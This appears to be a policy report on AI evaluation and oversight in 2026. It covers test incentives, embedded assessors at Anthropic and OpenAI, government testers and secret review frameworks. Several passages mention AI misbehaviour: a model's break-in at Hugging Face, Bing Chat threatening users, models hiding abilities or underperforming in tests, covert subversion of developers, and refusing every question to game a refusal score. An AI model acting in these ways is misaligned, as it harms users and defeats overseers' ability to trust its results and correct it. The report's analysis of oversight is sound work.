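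The direction of the error also differs between kinds of test. A company wants a high score on a benchmark that it uses for marketing, where leaked questions and practice exaggerate the model's ability. On a test of dangerous abilities, the same leaks would make the model look more dangerous than it is and cause false positives. A developer that wanted to avoid a restriction would need a low score on that test, which it could get by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. On a safeguard test, it would want a high score, and an inflated one could clear a dangerous model.

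Gasser and colleagues say that any fixed test of jailbreak resistance will lose its value as developers train models to pass it. That is plausible, but all their worked examples are capability benchmarks.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic described this problem in a November post. A model could score well on a refusal test about suicide by declining every question, and so fail the people who need help. The example shows that a refusal score is easy to manipulate, but it isn't evidence that developers do so. China's limit on unnecessary refusals guards against the same problem.

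OpenAI's results for Astra are harder to interpret. The model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI used new training techniques to make it more robust. OpenAI also trained Astra to respect security restrictions, which is what the honeypot tests measure. Astra may be much safer, or its scores may partly reflect that it has learned what OpenAI tests for. OpenAI planned to attack the model further with new automated red-teamers, which should be more informative than the old jailbreaks.

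There is some evidence that developers don't always aim for the convenient answer. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating, even though this slowed the model's development and release. A high rating can also advertise a powerful model, so the case isn't conclusive.

Testers could directly check an established jailbreak test with the method Zhang, Da and colleagues used in their arithmetic study. They would write new attacks of the same kinds and difficulty and compare models' scores on the two sets. Much lower scores on the new attacks would show that the old test had started to clear models it should have flagged. Gasser and colleagues recommend that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone checks that it still measures what it should, and this comparison would be a practical way to check.

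## Who should do the testing, and why should anyone accept the result?

How often a test clears a dangerous model depends partly on who runs it. A tester who has little access to the model will miss things, and one who needs the developer's approval to publish may have to leave out the most important findings. People affected by the decision also need reason to believe the tester would have reported bad news. The table compares five possible testers.

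| Tester | Who pays | Access | Right to publish | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | Complete | The developer decides, beyond what laws require | The developer |
| A contractor with a narrow task | Presumably the developer, though reports rarely say | What the task requires | Often only with the developer's approval | The developer |
| An assessor embedded in the company | Donors, in METR's case | From one training run to most of what staff see | Yes, with redactions | The developer |
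| A government institute | Taxpayers | In Britain and the US, what developers agree to share | UK AISI publishes; CAISI has mostly stopped | The government, while developers can withhold models |
| A validated auditor | Probably the developer, as in financial auditing | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The last row is mostly empty because Illinois's audits don't start until 2028 and California has only just created a process for validating auditors. Unlike other government testers, the EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

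Money is less of a problem than one might expect. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Donations fund its work, and in August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, several times CAISI's annual budget.

But METR can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. It lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023 and worked with the developer on 12. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator that annoys an American developer could lose access to that company's next model, even if it never took the company's money.

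Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so they propose a common way to describe types and levels of access. Without one, two companies can both announce an "independent evaluation" even if one evaluator had the model for a few days and the other worked on site at the company.

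### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams since October. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

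Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms don't seem to have applied to METR's November study of how fast Anthropic is developing AI, from which the company removed most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the study was separate from the embedded programme. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them partly on safety grounds, arguing that helping other developers to go faster would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its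 trade secrets.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the permitted grounds for redaction as customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture. An explanation of what is speeding up Anthropic's research would fall only partly under these grounds, if at all. METR's first attempt to publish such evidence will therefore be a hard test of the new terms.

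Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also have a different legal position, because they work for a regulator and a bank can't ask them to leave.

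Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the bottom tier. An outsider's unedited opinion would be especially useful on biology, because Anthropic's own tests have been least conclusive there. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

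METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, explained how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to update the report.

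### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks the organisations are well chosen but the terms fall far short of the promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
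| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results on internal-only models |
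| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside models | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Under the terms Apollo has published, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

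The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said interviews help outsiders "find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

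These rules give an employee with bad news good reason to stay silent. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees will have noticed them. All three said the company was retreating from Altman's promise.

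OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the harshest account, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes match the assessors' announcements fairly well.

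Narrow assessments can still find real problems. This autumn a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But the assessments only answer questions within a scope that OpenAI has agreed to. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but the first assessment covers a single training run. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

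A plaintiff can use a lawsuit to obtain records that a company would rather keep private, which no invited assessor can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented these assessments partly as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called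 the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside check on the same question
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

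The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which is broad enough to cover either a large accounting firm hired for a year or a pair of researchers invited for a week. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

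The outsider's task is also limited to assessing whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. So an auditor could truthfully report that a weak monitoring system works as designed.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), each company will form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The companies will also announce by that day how they plan to introduce technical controls, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then too. Stan (2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

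OpenAI's four assessors aren't really auditors of its controls, though OpenAI could argue that having them already meets the December deadline. Apollo's work will come close to an audit, since it will check whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect subversion. METR's planned assessment of the monitoring system would come closer, but METR and OpenAI haven't agreed on its scope.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually make audits comparable. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Lawyers may therefore advise the companies to agree on as little as possible. Having a public body write the standards would avoid most of this problem.

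### CAISI stops publishing

NIST exists largely to write standards, so its unit CAISI seemed a natural public tester. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it published its first evaluation in November 2024, jointly with its British counterpart. The public could learn a lot from it. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of cyber tasks at the non-expert level and 36% at the apprentice level, and that jailbreaks got it to give answers its safeguards should have prevented.

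In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary testing scheme. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which the Hindustan Times carried. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role.

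CAISI continued to test models internally, and in July it still published its report on the Chinese model Kimi K3. If the government publishes its findings about Chinese models but withholds those about American ones, readers can't compare the two, and Chinese companies have a better reason to call the results political.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Some officials attributed the removal of Collin Burns in April to the White House's feud with Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

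The Associated Press also reported in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about it. Critics fear officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the president's staff could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

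CAISI had little influence on the decision to restrict Claude Fable 5, so a direct line to the White House might have helped its testers then. But an informal line leaves few records, so if the White House changed a report, nobody outside would be able to tell. CAISI also has no permanent legal basis that would protect its staff if they objected.

### The dispute over British testing

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's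 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in response to an American request.

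On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how secure the institute's access was, he said that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

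The American request had some logic, since a government might want to fix its own systems before another government gets a new hacking tool. But it would have made the better-funded tester wait for the weaker one, and left the public without a second opinion before release, when it would have been most useful.

### The case for secret rules

The administration's framework for testing models before release is still secret. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) couldn't establish whether the administration was keeping it secret for national security, to avoid input from outside experts, or for some other reason.

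There are two good arguments for some secrecy. First, developers can practise for a test if they know what is in it, and if they know the threshold, they could stop trying to draw out a model's abilities just short of it. Second, a cyber threshold may itself be sensitive, because hostile governments can learn from it which hacking skills American agencies think they can't defend against.

The argument about gaming has a weakness, however, because the government shares the framework with the developers, who are the ones who could game the test. It shuts out everyone else, including the academics who might notice a developer gaming it. Secrecy would work much better against gaming if officials published the rules and kept the test questions from the companies.

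The argument about hostile governments is stronger, but it applies to only part of the framework. Officials could keep the tasks and the exact threshold classified and still publish who decides, how many attempts a model gets, and how a developer can contest the outcome. CAISI published results from private benchmarks for months without releasing the questions.

People on the left and right have called for publication of the framework. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House in September asking for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

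The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and got 132 pages, but officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead counsel, argued that criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and lead to mistakes that greater transparency could avoid. The lawsuit was continuing.

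The coalition also argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting, so the exclusion may not have been complete.

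A company that has read the framework can prepare for the right tests and plan a release date around the review, while others can ask whether their model qualifies but have to guess when planning. Few small developers build models near the probable threshold, so the advantage in testing is limited for now. Secrecy may matter more to smaller companies that want to use the new models, because the framework also covers the "trusted partners" who get them early.

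### The NSA as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonpartisan policy organisation, reads the executive order as having the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no one outside the process with the relevant expertise to catch errors.

Suppose the NSA's benchmark has the same kind of flaw as some public ones and mostly measures the ability to write exploits. The agency would apply it to every model, and the results would still agree with its own standard. A developer might notice the flaw but would have little reason to report it if it worked in the developer's favour, while an independent assessor would at least have a reason to look for it.

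The federation's remedy has two parts:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in the programme that authorises cloud services for government use.
- NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for who can become a trusted partner. At present there are no public criteria.

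The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model qualifies. They also have secure facilities and staff who have worked on AI and cybersecurity. The federation concedes that an extra step would take time and resources, which matters when the government has at most 30 days with a model.

The proposal is weaker on independence from the government. The research centres depend on Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. The centres would probably catch technical mistakes, because that is their job, but they would be less likely to say that the NSA had set the threshold too low for political reasons. However, they could assess classified benchmarks without making them public, so the strongest argument for secrecy doesn't count against the proposal.

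### Alarming results can be good for business

Companies may hide bad results, but Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they can also gain from alarming ones. A test showing that a model can scheme or hack also shows that it is clever. Such findings support OpenAI's claim to be close to human-level AI, and developers can promote them by choosing what to feature in their reports. The news media like them too, so evaluators are under pressure to look for dramatic abilities, even though what a model tends to do may matter more.

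If Leicht is right, an official can't treat an alarming result as reliable just because the company published it against its apparent interest. Companies' incentive to publish such results has probably weakened since he wrote, because alarming results can now disrupt a company's business. Anthropic lost two products for almost three weeks in June, and OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. But the incentive hasn't disappeared. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before worried safety researchers, but it came as the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may have read it as good news.

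METR's handling of that study shows that an independent tester can correct estimates that are too low as well as ones that are too high. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and faster individuals don't make a whole company equally faster. METR rejected the most sensational number and found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

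Evaluators have interests of their own. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share donors with the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so those groups are in effect arguing for their sister organisations' funding. Dan Hendrycks faced a similar conflict of interest when he helped draft SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the conflict cost the bill support.

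He would prefer evaluators to be ordinary companies with no political mission, and governments or civil society groups to commission the tests. The first change alone would make things worse, because a commercial evaluator would be tempted to please its customer to get repeat business. It works only if the customer is not the developer. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI meets that condition, since each company chose its own assessors.

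### Accurate but not legitimate, and the reverse

Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up was probably accurate, but outsiders at first had little reason to accept it. The system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, but Anthropic had an interest in the answer and outsiders couldn't check the data. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled. That estimate was higher because it also covered models that Anthropic hadn't released, and Anthropic's number was within METR's margin of error. Anthropic's number became much easier to accept once METR, which had no financial stake in the company, had seen the data.

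Acceptance is still partial. METR concedes that the redactions require the public to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, so its reputation partly substitutes for published evidence.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had the opposite problem. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, none of them on OpenAI's staff, carried it out and published their findings along with the limits of their work. Few people would object to these investigators, but they had only six days on site, over three visits, and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

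An official could reasonably accept that report as honest and still be wrong to rely on its details. The investigators mainly needed more time and better access, which only OpenAI could give them, so more independence wouldn't have helped. The secret federal framework might have the opposite problem, with capable testers whose results outsiders can't check. The NSA may well have better hackers, more computing power and more time with some models than any nonprofit. Even if its classified benchmark were the best cyber test in the world, a developer whose model it wrongly flagged would have no published standard to point to, and the public would have no way to find out about a dangerous model it cleared.

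## Should policy decisions rest on evaluations at all?

More accurate tests and more independent testers would not settle how much weight officials should give the results. Some researchers want officials to use whatever test results exist, however flawed. Others think that a test can justify restricting a model but not releasing one, that waiting for evidence mainly helps AI companies, or that tests make political choices look like technical measurements. Some rules rely much less on testing models, but all still involve some measurement.

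### The case for using imperfect tests

Officials make decisions about AI whether or not they have good information. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that even a bad test gives them some information, and that officials who understand what it measured can allow for its flaws. Using the test is then better than "evidence-free policymaking", which Manheim considers very common. Many people who predicted that AI would not match humans at particular tasks were wrong, and some of them still look for reasons to ignore the evidence.

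The argument holds only if officials know what the testers did, what the score implies and what should happen as a result, because information that changes nobody's behaviour has no value. Manheim calls both the reporting of tests and the interpretation of scores "currently a mess". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public testing before release without waiting for perfect rules.

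In theory, extra information can't hurt decision-makers who interpret it correctly, because they can ignore it, but officials misread results. In the earlier example of a regulator with one test, releasing every model that passed a weak test did more harm than restricting every model without testing. British ministers left out most of the testers' caveats when they wrote to businesses about Claude Mythos Preview. Manheim's argument therefore works best when officials weigh a result alongside other evidence. If a law ties a decision to a fixed score, nobody may have the chance to allow for the test's flaws.

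Some people go further and say that governments shouldn't adopt costly rules until there is good evidence of danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected that an earlier safety bill addressed future risks that nobody had observed. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of older computer systems. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy".

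Manheim's argument doesn't support this stronger claim. A flawed test can be better than no test, even if governments should sometimes act without one. Demanding evidence is more reasonable if people agree in advance what evidence would be enough. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists make a virus next year and someone who thinks it never will can both accept a rule that takes effect only if tests show that AI can do this. Without such an agreement, opponents of regulation can ask for more evidence whenever some is produced.

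### Tests can show danger but not safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why a clean test result isn't enough to justify a release. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do that task.
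2. If the model fails, it may still be able to do the task, because testers can't know whether they drew out its full ability.
3. A developer who says a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability has to show that the ability is absent.
4. Failing the test doesn't show that.

Testers can miss much of what a model can do. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

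Companies try to leave a safety margin by watching for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody knows how large the gap between the two is, or whether there is one. If the gap is small, a model could cross it between two rounds of tests. At METR's latest estimate of how fast time horizons double, they would more than triple between tests held six months apart.

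They are less pessimistic about assessing the risk of people misusing AI, because testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. An AI system acting on its own is harder to assess, because it could use abilities that no tester had found or deliberately do badly in tests.

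One reply is that officials rarely need proof of safety. In the earlier example, a pass on the strongest test made danger unlikely enough to justify a release. But officials can rely on a pass only if they know what share of dangerous models the test catches. That share depends on how well testers elicit a model's abilities, which Barnett and Thiergart think testers can't verify. Testers could estimate it by training models to hide abilities and seeing how often their colleagues find them. The estimate would hold only for abilities hidden in similar ways, but it would be better than a guess.

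A broader reply is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, in which evaluations are only one part. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, that its safeguards would block the request if it could, and that monitoring would stop an attack in progress. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000.

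The mistakes often aren't independent, though. OpenAI underestimated its model before the Hugging Face break-in, and because of that estimate nobody was monitoring the model, so two layers of protection failed at once. Safeguards and monitoring also need tests, which have the same weakness as tests of capability. A red team can prove that safeguards can fail by finding a jailbreak, but if it finds none, it may not have looked hard enough. A safety case makes a release decision less dependent on any one test, but it still relies on tests to show that something won't happen.

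*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety cases, including that they have considered every way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real dangers, and that testers have drawn out the model's abilities. Outside experts would review the justifications for these assumptions, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring developers to tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their safety argument would fail.

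The authors think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. Their rule, applied strictly, would probably stop work on the most advanced models now. Someone who agrees with their analysis of tests but rejects that consequence has to decide how much uncertainty about safety to accept, and better testing can't settle that.

Barnett and Thiergart still want testing to continue. They recommend cautious red lines that require a developer to halt development if a test finds a dangerous ability, and to resume only when it can make a better case for safety. Passing the tests would not be enough to show that a model is safe. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because test results were inconclusive.

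### Waiting for evidence can mean never acting

Casper and colleagues argue that policymakers who rely only on existing evidence will neglect some risks, because the evidence is biased. Developers hold much of it and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so harms that appear only in wide use get less attention.

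There may be no evidence of a new kind of disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Those nine successes alone couldn't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

Companies can exploit this uncertainty. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. Casper and colleagues also found that the 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors.

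Their solution depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt disclosure rules sooner, because they cost less and produce the missing evidence.

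The paper lists 15 measures of this kind, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one. Several US states have since required some of the others. Events in 2026 also supported the claim that developers hold the evidence. The European Commission learned of some AI incidents from the press, and Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's study of its research.

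The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can misuse calls for more evidence, but such a call can be reasonable even when it suits a company. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence. The evidence that AI can attack computer networks is now strong too, but the evidence on biological weapons is still ambiguous.

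A more serious objection is that process rules don't always produce useful evidence. A 1993 law requires US federal agencies to set goals and report whether they met them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how some agencies used the law for serious planning while others treated it as paperwork, and how agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. California's SB 53 gives AI companies a similar reason to keep their commitments vague.

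Casper and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They suggest letting courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors, so that unusually sparse documentation could count against it. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed did this. They also propose risk assessments by developers and outsiders, so they want more evaluation, but they object to requiring strong results before regulating at all.

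### Political choices inside technical measures

Anyone who designs a test has to decide whose safety matters, which abilities count as dangerous, and which languages and social groups to include. Abdu and Jacobs compare this with writing formal technical standards. Standards bodies face similar choices, but they have procedures for reaching consensus among experts and other interested people. AI evaluations usually lack such procedures, and often come from the companies that sell the models. When officials and companies talk about evaluations as if they were standards, they give the tests unjustified authority, and the choices behind them go unnoticed.

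One such choice is how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to restrict a safe one. In the earlier example, this determined whether a pass was good enough. Tests can't determine this, but anyone who sets a pass mark takes a position on it. The EU's Code lets companies define their own risk tiers, so developers initially make this choice for the public.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 16 experts and reviewed research for *Under the radar?* (2024). It found that evaluations alone can't establish whether a model is safe in real conditions. It also found that developers could choose which tests to run, and that the people affected by AI systems had little part in designing the tests. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, told UKAuthority that policymakers "should be wary about basing policy decisions on [evaluations] alone".

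The institute also judged that evaluations were, at the time, most workable for exploring risks to set priorities, less so for investigating a particular model or company, and least so for licensing or mandatory testing before release. Two years later, US officials did something close to licensing when they held back GPT-5.6 during further tests. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute still found limited evidence that current ways of checking AI systems work, and that many depended on organisations assessing themselves.

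But officials who stopped using tests would still have to make the political choice of how much risk to accept. Without any measurement of GPT-5.6, outsiders would have found officials' reasoning even harder to examine. Critics can challenge a published threshold. For example, anyone can read the list of risks and the pass mark in China's standard and object to either. The US government's secret threshold is much more vulnerable to Abdu and Jacobs' criticism.

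Abdu and Jacobs accept that "governance by evaluation is not the problem". They want experts and the public to agree on standards before testers measure models against them. Reaching agreement would take time, and the resulting tests could be out of date when they appeared. Legislators could reduce the delay by deciding how much risk is acceptable and who may grant exceptions, and leaving the test questions to specialists who can change them quickly.

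### Computing power and company size

Some legal triggers don't require anyone to test a model, such as the EU's threshold for computing power and California's for annual revenue.

Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost for process rules, because mistakes do little harm. If the threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They accept that computing power and cost are poor guides to danger, and that restrictions on releasing models would need more careful analysis.

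These triggers still depend on measurement, but of simpler things. A developer has to count its computing operations honestly, and a regulator has to be able to check the count. Revenue is easier to verify because auditors already check it. The larger problem is that better algorithms can make a model more dangerous without more computing power, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and a company with little revenue can release a very capable model. To know when a threshold is out of date, legislators need evidence about what models can do. In practice, the triggers decide which companies have to test their models, so they make testing more selective without replacing it.

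### Liability and incident reports

Under liability rules, a company pays for harm after it happens, so officials don't have to predict which models will cause it. But a court still has to establish that the model caused the harm and often that the developer was careless. Test results could be important evidence on both questions.

Liability on its own can also discourage testing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about putting safety concerns in writing, because a lawyer could use the documents against them. They cite a 1981 case against Ford as an example of how internal records can hurt a company in court. They propose requiring the records, so that a company can't protect itself by keeping none. Even then, liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cause more damage than it could pay for.

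Incident reports, which the EU and California already require, are more direct evidence of harm than results on a simulated task. But they depend on how an incident is defined and on someone noticing it. A low count can mean that a model is safe or that its developer monitors it badly, much as a low score on a dangerous task can mean weak ability or weak elicitation. Regulators also need to know how much people use a model, because ten incidents in a thousand uses are far more worrying than ten in a billion.

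Incident reports arrive too late to prevent the incidents they describe, but reports of near misses can prevent later incidents. Regulators can also check whether earlier tests were sound by comparing these reports with what the developer predicted before release.

### Trials in real use

Ho and colleagues compare benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits and conclude that none can show the causal effect of an AI system. A benchmark can show that a model diagnoses diseases accurately, but not whether patients do better in a hospital that uses it. Measuring that requires a control group, such as similar patients whose doctors don't have the tool.

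Results from testing and real use can differ greatly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

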